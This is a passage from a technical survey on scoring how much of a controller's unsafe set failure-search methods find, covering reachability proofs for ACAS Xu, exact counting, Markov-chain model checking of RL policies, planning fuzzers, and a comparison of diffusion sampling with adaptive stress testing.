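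Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a few chosen states, which behaved as the BRT predicted, but they report no random check of this kind. Each of their BRTs also applies to one runway at one time of day. Some states fail only in the morning and others only at night, so a falsifier that can vary the time of day needs a reference set for each time.

### When a proof leaves cells undecided

A method that analyzes whole cells of states, not only grid points, can prove that a cell contains no failures. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) does this for a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, one of five ReLU networks scores five commands (fly straight, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second), and the aircraft follows the command with the lowest score. A run starts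 when the aircraft first detects an intruder 8,000 feet away, and it fails if the two come within 500 feet of each other. Both aircraft fly at fixed speeds and the intruder never turns, so the intruder's position on a circle and its heading define the starting state.

Clavière and colleagues divided these starting states into 198,764 cells and checked each cell as follows:

1. They computed boxes guaranteed to contain every state that the two aircraft could reach in the next second.
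2. They computed a range for each of the network's five scores over the current box, and kept every command that could have the lowest score.
3. They followed each of these commands separately, merging boxes when there were more than five.
4. If no box touched the collision zone before the encounter ended, the cell was proved safe. Otherwise, they split it into eight smaller cells and tried again, up to twice.

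After about 12 days, the reachability computation had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe and left the other 9.7% undecided. The boxes are always at least as large as the true set of reachable states, so a box can touch the collision zone even though no real run does. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* reports that some neural versions of ACAS Xu do fail in closed loop, but its starting states and speeds may differ from those used here.

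A falsifier can still get a score on such a system. At most 9.7% of the starting states are unsafe, so

recall ≥ share confirmed to fail / share not proved safe.

Suppose a search confirmed failures over 2% of the starting states. Its recall would be at least 2/9.7, or about 21%, and could be as high as 100% if the rest of the undecided part were safe. An upper limit below 100% requires proof that some states the search missed are unsafe. For instance, if a proof showed that another 1% of the starting states fail, recall would be at most 2/3, or about 67%.

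A failing run shows only that one starting state is unsafe, so "failures over 2%" needs a unit. The simplest unit is the cell, which counts as unsafe if any state in it fails. The 2% would then be about 4,000 cells, and finding a failure in each would take at least that many simulations. Recall by region is harder to bound, because a group of adjoining undecided cells may contain no failure regions or several.

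The bound also varies with the type of encounter. Clavière and colleagues proved only about 75% of starting states safe when the intruder approaches from the left or right. Confirming failures over 2% of those starts would guarantee a recall of just 8% there. Splitting the cells further would raise the guarantee, as would searching the undecided cells more heavily, which they suggest as future work. The cells already proved safe are a useful check, because a failure reported in one of them means that either the proof has an error or the falsifier's simulator doesn't match the model in the proof.

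### Regions where the camera sees the same image

The unsafe set can be computed exactly for some camera-based controllers. A digital image has a finite number of pixels, so moving the camera slightly often leaves the image unchanged. The network gives the same command whenever it receives the same image.

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, used this to verify a model of a drone that follows a road. The scene is made of coloured triangles. In their camera model, the image stays the same as long as every corner of every visible triangle stays in the same pixel and no triangle enters or leaves the view, so they can compute a region of camera positions that all give the same image. Their method splits the starting region into such pieces and runs the network once for each. It then moves each piece by the resulting command, checks whether it hit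 an obstacle on the way, and splits it again at its new position. It stops when every piece has reached the target or one has collided.

This answers the safety question exactly for the model, without looking inside the network. It could also be extended to compute the exact unsafe set. All the states in a piece receive the same command, so the piece moves without changing shape. A program could continue past the first collision, cut out the colliding part of each piece, and shift it back to its starting position. The combined volume of these parts would be the volume of the unsafe set. Habeeb and colleagues do not report this volume.

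The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. Most of the starting regions are one-centimetre cubes, the drone travels about 9.5 metres, and the images in most scenes are only 49 × 49 pixels. The model assumes that the drone never rotates and always moves forwards. Even so, the exact method reached its 30-minute limit on a scene with 66 edges. A faster version groups pieces that lead to the same command and checks whether any apparent collision is a false alarm. This version produced a verdict for every scene, although one needed a smaller starting region.

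Habeeb and colleagues also built a falsifier from these regions. It first explores the pieces whose command points most directly towards obstacles, and it keeps going after a collision. In 30-minute runs on each of nine scenes, they compared it with random simulations that used the same kind of priority. The region-based search found between 1 and 12 collisions in the seven scenes where simulation found none. In the other two, it found 8 and 3 collisions, compared with 23 and 15 for simulation.

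The first result probably comes more from the use of regions than from the priorities. The exact safety checker has no priority rule, yet in five of the seven scenes the first path it explored led to a collision. A piece counts as colliding if any part of it touches an obstacle, even if a random point in the piece would almost always be safe. The collision counts are also hard to compare because the region-based search counts pieces, while simulation counts single runs. Neither count can be converted to recall because the total number of collisions in each scene is unknown.

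### Counting unsafe inputs exactly

An ordinary verifier determines only whether a network has any unsafe input in a given box. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use such a verifier to count all the unsafe inputs. The algorithm first checks whether any input in the box violates the requirement. If none does, the box is safe. It then checks whether any input satisfies the requirement. If none does, the whole box is unsafe. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. In the paper's small example, the network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs are unsafe.

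The same method works on the first step of the ReLU example, where starts between 0.59505 and 0.60505 fail. After eight rounds of halving, which take 32 questions, the algorithm has proved that a section of this strip 0.0074 long fails. Another 0.0074 is undecided, half of it at each end, and everything else is safe for one step. The strip's true length, 0.0100, lies between the proved length of 0.0074 and the combined length of 0.0148. If a falsifier had found exactly the proved section, these bounds would put its recall between 50% and 100%, and its true recall would be 74%. The algorithm can't miss the strip because of where the halving points fall, since the verifier checks every input in a box and not only sample points.

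Counting unsafe inputs exactly is #P-complete, as is counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and Marzari and colleagues say that it is infeasible for even moderately large networks. They also describe a randomised method that gives a lower bound on the share of unsafe inputs, with a stated probability of being correct. A lower bound on the size of the unsafe set gives an upper bound on recall. For example, if at least 5% of all inputs were unsafe, a search that had found 1% of all inputs to be unsafe would have a recall of at most 20%. Together with the bound from undecided cells, this would give a range for recall even when the exact set cannot be computed.

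The count covers unsafe inputs to a network, not starting states from which the closed loop fails. Counting those states would require chaining copies of the network and a model of the system, as in the ReLU example, and each copy makes verification harder.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the volume of violations a method has found divided by the volume of all violations, which matches recall by volume. These are violations of a safety certificate, a separate network that marks a region of states as safe. The closed loop should never leave this region. A state in the region is a violation if it breaks the safety requirement or if the next state falls outside the region.

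Clement and colleagues argue that the usual search for violations, which follows gradients from local starting points, can find none even when some exist in parts of the space it never reached. They instead train decision trees on random samples to outline the regions of violations, aiming for a preset coverage, such as 95%, with high confidence. This coverage target resembles a recall target for a search, but it applies to errors in a certificate rather than failures of the controller.

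### No falsifier has a score yet

A limited search of the literature found no study that measures the recall of adaptive stress testing, or any other falsifier, against an unsafe set computed by reachability. Computing time doesn't seem to be the obstacle. On the taxiing aircraft, one trial with the 1,500 simulations that the ARCH competition allows would take 2.5 hours at 6 seconds per run, and ten trials would take about a day. The reference set would take another 6.5 hours to compute, plus the time to check it by simulation.

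A falsifier that varies the starting state could be scored directly on this BRT. Adaptive stress testing is harder to score because it searches over disturbances that the BRT leaves out, such as the pixel changes that Julian and colleagues used.

An evaluator can add disturbances to the BRT by replacing V(x', t + Δt) in the backward update with its lowest value over all allowed disturbances. The BRT then contains every state from which at least one disturbance sequence causes a failure. The evaluator could run adaptive stress testing from many of these states and count how often it finds a failing sequence. This would measure recall over starting states, but not the share of failing sequences found from each state or the probability of the missed ones. Those probabilities are easier to compute in a model with finitely many states.

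## Exact probabilities from finite-state models

If a system has finitely many states and its disturbances have known probabilities, a program can compute the probability of failure from every state. An evaluator can then calculate how much failure probability a falsifier missed without listing the missed failures.

### From a trained policy to a Markov chain

The environment model is a Markov decision process, which lists every state, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after each action. When a fixed, trained policy chooses the actions, the model becomes a Markov chain, which lists the states and the probability of each step between them.

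*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that builds this chain for a neural network. The tool runs the network on the initial state to get its action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. A program called Storm then computes the chain's probabilities. The tool needs only the network's actions, so the network's size doesn't matter.

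One example is Frozen Lake, a standard task in which an agent crosses ice to reach a frisbee without falling into the water. Because the ice is slippery, a move goes in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise to one side or the other. Under the trained network's control, the agent can reach 14 of the model's 17 states and falls into the water with probability 0.18.

To get this number, let v(s) be the probability of failure from state s. It is 1 if s is a failure and 0 if the run has ended safely. Otherwise,

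v(s) = the sum, over all next states s', of (probability of moving from s to s') × v(s').

With a time limit, a program can compute the probabilities backwards from the last step. Without one, states can lead back to each other, so the program solves all the equations together or repeats the update until the values converge.

A hand calculation on the usual 4 × 4 map, with squares numbered 0 to 15 row by row, reproduces the 0.18. Gross and colleagues report that the network moves left on square 6 and down on square 9. The other choices used here are the ones that fit their results. The equations are

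- v₆ = (1 + v₉ + v₁₀)/3
- v₉ = (v₉ + v₁₀ + v₁₃)/3
- v₁₀ = (v₆ + v₉ + v₁₄)/3
- v₁₃ = (v₉ + v₁₃ + v₁₄)/3
- v₁₄ = (v₁₃ + v₁₄ + 0)/3

The 1 in the first equation stands for the water to the left of square 6, and the 0 in the last stands for the frisbee. The solutions are 8/17, 3/17, 4/17, 2/17 and 1/17. The agent always gets from the start to square 9, so its risk at the start is 3/17, or 0.18.

Every square in these equations has some chance of failure, so a set of "all states from which the system can fail" would include every square. An evaluator has to choose a threshold, such as a 5% risk, or score disturbance sequences instead of states. It also matters whether a failure was avoidable. An agent could avoid falling in by pacing along the top row forever, but it would never reach the frisbee.

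### Policies that choose at random

Some trained policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities set by the network. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) handles these by multiplying the probability of each transition by the probability that the policy chooses the action that causes it. If the policy moves up 30% of the time, and moving up leads to state B 20% of the time, this adds 6 percentage points to the probability of reaching B.

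They trained a two-layer network to avoid two moving obstacles on a small grid. The resulting chain has 15,625 states, and the probability of a collision within 100 steps is 0.84. The computation took 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain. Random simulation would find a collision almost immediately, so this policy would be a poor test of whether a falsifier can find a first failure, but the falsifier's recall could still be low.

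Simplifying a policy before testing it can completely change the risk. In a wall-climbing game, Gross and Spieker found a collision probability of 0 when the policy always took its most likely action, and 1 when it sampled actions at random, as it was trained to do. A falsifier that tested only the simplified version would find none of the real policy's failures.

Memory limits the size of these models. Gross and colleagues tried a similar obstacle task on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. On a 10 × 10 grid, the full model has about 119 million transitions, too many for Storm. The policy's chain leaves out the actions the policy never takes, so it has only 29 million transitions and fits. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the chain is too large. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the method to a model of intensive care that is small enough to check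 in full, but notes that larger environments may not be.

### Ten disturbances in a row

Suppose a system fails if a disturbance with probability 0.1 per step occurs ten times in a row within 20 steps. Each step either has the disturbance or doesn't, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences.

If the first run of ten ends at step 10, the first ten steps are fixed and the other ten are free. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences with a total probability of 0.1¹⁰. If the first run of ten ends at a later step, the step just before the run must be free of disturbance, which fixes eleven steps and leaves nine free. This gives 512 sequences with a total probability of 0.9 × 0.1¹⁰. The run can end at any of the ten steps from 11 to 20, so

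- number of failing sequences = 1,024 + 10 × 512 = 6,144;
- failure probability = 0.1¹⁰ × (1 + 10 × 0.9) = 10⁻⁹.

Backward recursion gives the same probability. Let v(r, t) be the probability of failure when the current run has length r and t steps remain. Then

v(r, t) = 0.1 × v(r + 1, t − 1) + 0.9 × v(0, t − 1),

with v(10, t) = 1, and v(r, 0) = 0 for any shorter run. The program computes about 200 values instead of checking a million sequences.

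The most likely failing sequences contain exactly ten disturbances, all in one run. There are 11 of these, because the run can start at any step from 1 to 11. Each has probability 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A search that returns one of them has found 1 of 6,144 failing sequences, which is 0.016% of them by count but about 3.5% of their total probability. The table groups the failing sequences by how many disturbances they contain beyond the required ten.

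| Extra disturbances | Failing sequences | Share by count | Share by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.2% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.6% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 405 | 6.6% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 960 | 15.6% | 4.6% |
| 4 or more | 4,668 | 76.0% | 0.9% |

A search that found every sequence in the first two rows would have a recall of 77% by probability but under 2% by count. Recall by count is misleading here because most failing sequences contain disturbances that play no part in the failure but make the sequence very unlikely.

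The evaluator computes recall by probability by adding up the probabilities of the distinct failing sequences found and dividing the sum by v at the start. If the simulator stops at failure, sequences exclude any later steps, and only 1,024 failing sequences remain. The most likely one then consists of ten disturbances starting at the first step and accounts for 10% of the failure probability. Because the stopping rule changes which sequences count as distinct, the evaluator must report where sequences end along with the score.

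### Why tree search gets no guidance

If a tree search receives a reward only when the system fails, every branch has the same estimated reward until the first failure, even if one run has nine disturbances and another has none. The search therefore can't use these estimates to choose between branches.

Adaptive stress testing also rewards likely disturbances, which makes failures even harder to find if the search has no measure of distance from failure. A step with the disturbance lowers the score by 2.3 (the negative logarithm of its probability, 0.1), while a step without it lowers the score by only 0.1. Among runs that don't fail, those with no disturbances score best, so the search learns to avoid the steps that lead to failure.

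The search may still find a failure by luck. If it uses the natural probabilities, it needs a billion runs on average. If it chooses each disturbance with probability one half, a run fails with probability 6,144/2²⁰, so it needs about 171 runs on average. But for a system that fails after 30 disturbances in a row within 60 steps, the same method needs about 67 million runs.

Rewarding longer runs of disturbances solves this problem. Suppose the distance from failure is ten minus the longest run of disturbances so far, and an episode that ends without a failure receives a penalty of 1,000 per unit of distance. Extending the longest run by one disturbance then reduces the penalty by 1,000 and lowers the likelihood term by only 2.2, so the search can build up the run one step at a time. This helps the search find a failure, but it doesn't reward finding the other 6,143.

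Run length is also an imperfect guide. After five disturbances in a row, the chance of failure is 10⁻⁵ with five steps left but zero with four. And on a real system, a tester may not know that failure depends on runs of this disturbance.

### Dynamic programming for driving scenarios

The exact failure probability v is a better guide than run length. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, use it to choose disturbances. If disturbance x has probability p(x) in state s and leads to state s', they choose it with probability

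p(x) × v(s')/v(s).

They prove that every run drawn this way ends in failure, and that each failing sequence appears in proportion to its real probability. The proof multiplies these terms along a run, which cancels every v except the first and the last. The last v is 1 because the run ends in failure.

In the ten-disturbance example, this rule raises the probability of a disturbance at the first step from 10% to 18%. If only ten steps remain and no run of disturbances has begun, the probability is 100%, because a step without a disturbance would rule out failure. A hundred simulations would contain about 65 different failing sequences on average, for a recall of about 1% by count and 50% by probability.

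Corso and colleagues applied the rule to a simulated car turning left onto a busy road. The car's controller is hand-written rather than learned. The disturbances change the other driver's acceleration, turn signal or intention to turn. Corso and colleagues divided position and speed into 15 values each, and their model has 900 states per vehicle and 810,000 for two. They then estimated v by dynamic programming, another name for this kind of backward recursion.

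With two cars, 16.7% of the runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% in simulation with natural probabilities. Choosing all disturbances equally often produced collisions in 5% of runs, but through much less likely sequences. If v were exact, every run from a state where a collision is possible would end in one. So some runs started where no collision was possible, the coarse grid made v inaccurate, or both.

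Five cars would need 900⁵, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, states. Corso and colleagues instead solved the problem for each pair of cars and trained a network to combine the results. They also let only one of the four other drivers deviate at each step, which cut the number of disturbances from 2,401 to 28. Their method had a failure rate of 22.2%, compared with 0.11% for plain simulation. However, the model no longer includes collisions that require two drivers to deviate in the same step, so no search can find them.

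This work is an early use of exact or nearly exact solutions in failure search, but it uses the solution to direct the search, not to check it independently. Corso and colleagues report failure rates and likelihoods, not recall. On a model small enough to compute v exactly, an evaluator could hide v from the falsifier and use it only to compute recall by probability.

### Testing the decisions that matter most

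Building a whole chain requires the policy's choice in every reachable state. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of choices needed by querying the policy only in states where its decision affects safety. The method, importance-driven testing, needs a complete model of the environment, so it isn't black-box or a falsifier in the sense used here, but it is useful for computing the reference set.

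For every state, the method computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the probability of staying safe. Wherever the policy's choice is still unknown, the optimistic estimate uses the safest choice and the pessimistic estimate uses the most dangerous one, so the true probability must lie between them. If the requirement is a 95% chance of staying safe, a state is proved safe when its pessimistic estimate is at least 95%, and unsafe when its optimistic estimate is below 95%.

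A state's importance is the difference between its best and worst actions, each measured by the optimistic estimate. If one action leads straight into lava and another leads to safety, the importance is 1. In the middle of an empty room every action leaves a safe way to continue, so the importance is 0. Each round of the method has four steps:

1. Compute both estimates for every state.
2. Rank the undecided states by importance.
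3. Ask the policy for its action in the highest-ranked states.
4. Delete the actions it didn't choose from the model.

The method can prove a state safe without testing it. Once tests show that the policy turns away from the lava on every adjacent square, its choices in the middle of the room no longer affect safety, because even the worst ones lead only to squares where it acts safely. But finding a bad decision lowers the optimistic estimate for the states that lead to it. This raises the importance of decisions in those states, so the next round tests them.

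Pranger and colleagues first tested a network trained to cross a room with lava and slippery tiles. The model has 196 states (49 squares with four directions each), and a state is safe only if the agent can never fall into the lava from it. After 33 queries to the network, the method had classified every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. A version that used the same model but chose its queries at random had to query nearly every state.

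Pranger and colleagues also ran random testing without the model, starting 10-step runs from random states, and found only a small number of the unsafe states. This is very close to measuring recall, because the controller was learned, the unsafe set was exact for the model, and a black-box search was scored by how many failing states it found. They plot both counts but don't report the ratio.

A larger experiment used drone controllers that other researchers had designed to be safe in wind. These controllers weren't trained networks. The model has 25,517 states. At the highest wind setting, the method found 775 states where the controller is unsafe although safe behaviour is possible. The method took 2,422 seconds, compared with 4,016 for the version with random questions. At the lowest wind setting, the times were 269 and 1,793 seconds.

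Random testing on the drone used a budget of 50,000 queries, with runs of up to three steps, and produced 1,120 failing tests at the highest wind setting. Dividing that number by the number of unsafe states wouldn't give recall, because a state counts as safe if the drone crashes less than 5% of the time, so one crash doesn't prove that a state is unsafe. The budget also limits recall. If every run used three queries, there were about 16,700 runs, and random starts would reach only about 48% of the states.

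For a trained skiing policy with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested 20% of each group. They counted a whole group as unsafe if any test failed, and as safe otherwise. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the result is no longer exact. If a group of 25 contains a single unsafe state, testing five of its states misses it 80% of the time.

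### Fuzzing learned policies in planning

Researchers in automated planning study a closely related question. They use fuzzers, programs that generate varied test cases, to look for states where a learned policy does worse than it could. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, call such a state a bug and search for bugs by random walks. Schuler (2023) points out that detecting all bugs exactly would amount to finding an optimal policy, and policies are trained because that is hard to do.

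These studies therefore mostly check the states that a fuzzer returns. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) let each fuzzer collect up to 100 states per task and counted how many could be confirmed as bugs. In a domain about unloading aircraft parts, the confirmed share rose from 35.9% with unguided walks to 51.8% with guidance towards detours in the policy's path. In a floor-painting domain, it fell from 11.3% to 5.2%. These percentages are failure rates among the collected states, not the share of all bugs found, because the bugs outside those states remain unknown.

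*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to safety. It defines a bug as a state from which the policy can fail but some other policy never would. Its fuzzers steer chance events towards unsafe states, and in most domains with chance events they found many more unsafe paths than uniform sampling did. For a state on such a path, an exact search could usually decide in a fraction of a second whether the failure was avoidable. This confirms the failures found but gives no information about the ones missed. Value iteration, which would compute the answer for all states, almost always ran out of its 12 GB of memory.

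In the block-stacking tasks, no fuzzer found an unsafe path in 1,000 attempts per task. As with the steam condenser in the ARCH competition, a score of zero doesn't rule out failures.

Exact risks could also separate a controller's mistakes from bad luck. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compute the risk of every action in every state, assuming the safest choices afterwards. They call a state critical if some but not all actions are too risky, and dangerous if all are. A recall score could count only failures in which the controller took one of the risky actions in a critical state.

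Two recent comparisons of fuzzers show why a known total would help. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) finds that a fuzzer designed to guide its tests with a coverage measure does better without that guidance. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that different fuzzers find almost entirely different failing starts, and that random testing is competitive, although many studies leave it out.

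The lack of overlap suggests that each fuzzer finds only a small part of the unsafe set. Two fuzzers that each drew 200 failures at random from a set of 1,000 would share about 40. But fuzzers don't draw at random, and two tests with continuous inputs almost never match exactly, even in the same failure region. On a finite model, the evaluator could count the failures that no fuzzer found.

### What a finite model leaves out

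Most physical systems have continuous states, so a finite model has to divide positions and speeds into cells. The computed probabilities are exact for the model but not for the system. The earlier ReLU example shows how large the difference can be. Its controller has a fault near 0.60 and otherwise shrinks the state by 10% per step. Suppose the model has states only at multiples of 0.02, and when a move ends between two of them, it splits the probability between them according to distance.

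From 0.68, the real system moves to 0.612, just outside the fault, and is safe from then on. But 0.612 lies between the model's states 0.60 and 0.62, so the model moves to 0.60 with probability 0.4 and to 0.62 with probability 0.6. Only the move to 0.60 leads to failure, so the model gives a failure probability of exactly 40% for a start that never fails in the real system, which has no randomness. A falsifier that correctly found no failure from 0.68 would lose recall.

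The chain can also miss a narrow fault that lies between its states, as the reachability computation did on a shifted grid. A falsifier that found this fault on the real system would get no credit for it, so an evaluator should add such faults to the reference set.

One remedy is to give each transition a range of probabilities that covers everything the controller could do within a cell. Gross and Spieker describe earlier work that does this for neural networks to get guaranteed bounds on the failure probability, but they say such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

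The model's states must also contain everything that affects the next step. If a model of the ten-disturbance system recorded only the latest step, a run of one disturbance and a run of nine would be the same state. For the same reason, Gross and Spieker's method requires a policy that decides from the current state alone. For a controller with memory, such as a recurrent neural network, the state would have to include that memory, which usually consists of many continuous numbers.

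## Long random simulation as a substitute for the exact set

Both the finite models and the grids require listing the cases in advance, which is impossible when the input is a long disturbance sequence. With noise in four sensor readings at each of 24 time steps, even a grid with only two settings per noise value would need 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) simulations.

The evaluator draws disturbances from their natural distribution, simulates each run and keeps the failures. If a run fails with probability p, collecting 1,000 failures takes about 1,000/p runs, whether the disturbance sequence has ten values or a thousand. Failures appear in proportion to their probability, so the share of them that a falsifier finds estimates its probability-weighted recall. With 1,000 reference failures, the standard error of that estimate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

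### Up to two billion simulations

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) used reference failures of this kind to score adaptive stress testing (AST) and two other methods. Its simplest problem has no controller. It draws two numbers from a standard normal distribution, and a draw fails if the second number is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. This gives two failure regions, in the upper left and upper right corners.

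The other four problems are closed loops:

- A feedback controller balances a pendulum against random torques, and fails if the pendulum tips more than 30 degrees to the left or right.
- A rule-based car drives straight across an intersection while another car turns into its lane. The noise affects the other car's observed position and velocity.
- A lunar lander must touch down on a landing pad, with noise in its observed horizontal position and orientation.
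- An automatic system must pull an F-16 out of a dive that starts at 600 feet, with noise in six observations of orientation and angular velocity.

All four controllers are hand-written, so the study is evidence about falsifiers and long disturbance sequences, but not about the failures that training produces.

| Problem | Values per sequence | Failure probability | Simulations | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
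| Pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁷ | 3.5 days |
| Intersection | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁶ | 4.2 days |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁹ | 520 days |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁷ | 4.7 days |

The lander's failures are about 200 times rarer than the F-16's, so it took over a hundred times as long, even though its sequences are only a third as long. Two billion simulations would give about 1,120 failures, slightly more than the 1,000 that Delecki and colleagues used as the reference set for each problem.

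### The three methods

The new method, DiFS, trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Here the samples are disturbance sequences, and the network also receives a number that sets how low the robustness should be. Training works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the natural distribution, simulate them, and train the model on the sequences and their robustness.
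2. Ask the model for 10,000 new sequences with robustness between the current target and the failure threshold.
3. Simulate them and lower the target to the level that the best half of the new runs reached (the best 30% for the F-16).
4. Retrain the model on the low-robustness runs collected so far, and repeat from step 2 until the target reaches the failure threshold.

Delecki and colleagues do not describe weighting these runs by their likelihood, so the model could produce failures in the wrong proportions. This makes the comparison with random simulation an important check.

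The cross-entropy method also moves towards failure in rounds, but it models the disturbances much more simply, as a mixture of two normal distributions. For AST, Delecki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses the disturbance at each step. Every method was given 50,000 simulations for the two-number problem and the pendulum, and 100,000 for the other three. The reported scores are averages over five runs.

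### Density and coverage

After training, Delecki and colleagues compared 1,000 failures from each method with the 1,000 reference failures. They compared the system's state trajectories, not the disturbances, using two metrics that Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020 for judging generative models.

Both metrics start by drawing a ball around each reference failure, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other references. Here k = 5. With M generated failures:

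- coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated failure;
- density is the total number of times a generated failure lies in a ball, divided by k × M.

Of the two metrics, only coverage resembles recall. Density shows whether the generated failures lie where real failures are common. A method that reproduced one failure region perfectly and missed another of equal size would have a coverage of about 0.5 but a density of about 1.

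Even a perfect method would not usually reach a coverage of 1. Suppose it produced 1,000 failures from the same distribution as the references. The nearest failures to any reference would be a random mix of generated ones and other references. The ball around that reference would contain no generated failure only if the five nearest were all references, which has a probability of about (1/2)⁵, or 3%. The expected coverage is therefore about 0.97. With k = 1 it would be 0.5, so coverage scores with different values of k are not comparable.

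Coverage also depends on the number of generated failures. One failure drawn from the true distribution lies in about five balls on average, so it covers about 0.5% of 1,000 references. A hundred such failures would cover about 38%.

### A high failure rate with almost no coverage

The full results appear in the paper's first version, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024).

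| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | DiFS | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.896 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.182 |
| | AST | 0.501 | 0.108 | 0.868 |
| Pendulum | DiFS | 0.872 | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.599 |
| | AST | 0.578 | 0.116 | 0.337 |
| Intersection | DiFS | 0.907 | 0.879 | 0.568 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.746 | 0.064 | 0.877 |
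| | AST | 0.367 | 0.049 | 0.851 |
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.653 | 0.876 | 0.667 |
| | Cross-entropy | – | – | 0 |
| | AST | 0.113 | 0.031 | 0.912 |
| F-16 | DiFS | 0.886 | 0.981 | 0.687 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.742 | 0.341 | 0.424 |
| | AST | 0.156 | 0.002 | 0.410 |

DiFS has the highest coverage on every problem. Its coverage of 0.981 on the F-16 is about what 1,000 new failures from random simulation would achieve. Its coverage on the two-number problem is doubtful, because the appendix gives 0.839, which differs from the main table even though the density and failure rate are the same.

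Ranking the methods by failure rate instead of coverage would have changed the winner on two problems. At the intersection, DiFS has the lowest failure rate of the three methods and by far the highest coverage. On the lander, 91% of AST's runs failed, but they covered only 3% of the reference failures.

The cross-entropy method scored 0.473 on the pendulum, with little variation between runs. It may have covered nearly all the failures in one direction and none in the other in every run, which would give a score of about 0.5 if the pendulum is equally likely to fall either way.

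AST's failure rate on the F-16 averages 0.410 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.489, about as large as it can be for numbers between 0 and 1 with this average. The most likely explanation is that two runs ended with a policy that failed nearly every time, while the other three almost never failed. The average coverage of 0.002 means two reference failures in 1,000. If only two runs contributed, each covered about five in 1,000, which is what one typical failure repeated a thousand times would cover.

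### Why AST covers so little

Delecki and colleagues attribute both AST's high failure rate on the lander and its low coverage to its objective of finding a single most likely failure.

Missing whole failure regions explains only part of the gap. The two corners of the two-number problem are equally likely, so a method that reproduced one corner perfectly would have a coverage of about 0.5. AST scored 0.108, which means it also missed most of the failures in the corners it did reach.

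Another reason is that the most likely failure can look very different from a typical one. In the example of ten disturbances in a row, the most likely failing sequences contain no extra disturbances, but sequences with extra disturbances account for over 60% of the failure probability. The difference grows with the number of noise values. Normally distributed noise is most likely at zero, so the most likely failing sequence has only the noise needed to cause the failure, while a random failing sequence has noise of ordinary size at every step.

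Suppose a failure occurs when a weighted sum of 1,200 independent standard normal values exceeds a threshold, which happens with probability 1 in 10,000. Treated as a vector, the most likely failing sequence has a length of about 3.7, while a typical one has a length of about 35. A search could therefore find exactly the sequence AST is designed to find and still be far from almost every reference failure. The state trajectories may be closer together than the disturbances, because the system smooths out some of the noise, but the F-16 result suggests they can remain far apart.

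### Is the comparison fair to AST?

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) defines the job of AST as finding the most likely path to a failure, which coverage does not measure. The right score would be the likelihood of the most likely failure found, but Delecki and colleagues do not report it. AST could have found the most likely F-16 failure in its two successful runs and still have a coverage near zero.

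Density and coverage use only samples from the trained policy, so they also leave out failures that AST found during training. AST ran up to 100,000 simulations in training, and some of the earlier ones may have failed in other ways. A user of a falsifier would keep those failures, and counting them might raise AST's coverage. Pooling many runs with different random seeds might raise it too. Neither change would alter AST's objective, though, and the low score is a good reason not to treat the output of a trained AST policy as a survey of how a system fails.

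A comparison with plain random search would have helped. Since each independent random failure covers about 0.5% of the references, its expected coverage is easy to work out:

| Problem | Expected failures from random search | Its expected coverage | AST's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 | 5% | 11.6% |
| Intersection | 20 | 9% | 4.9% |
| Lunar lander | 0.06 | 0.03% | 3.1% |
| F-16 | 11 | 5% | 0.2% |

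Random search would beat both AST and the cross-entropy method's 6.4% at the intersection, and it would beat AST on the F-16. It would lose on the lander, where it would most likely find no failures. This fits the parking results, in which random search's advantage over NSGA-II shrank as failures became rarer. The table somewhat favours random search, because random search's figures include every failure found with the budget, while AST's leave out those found in training.

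### Cars at an intersection

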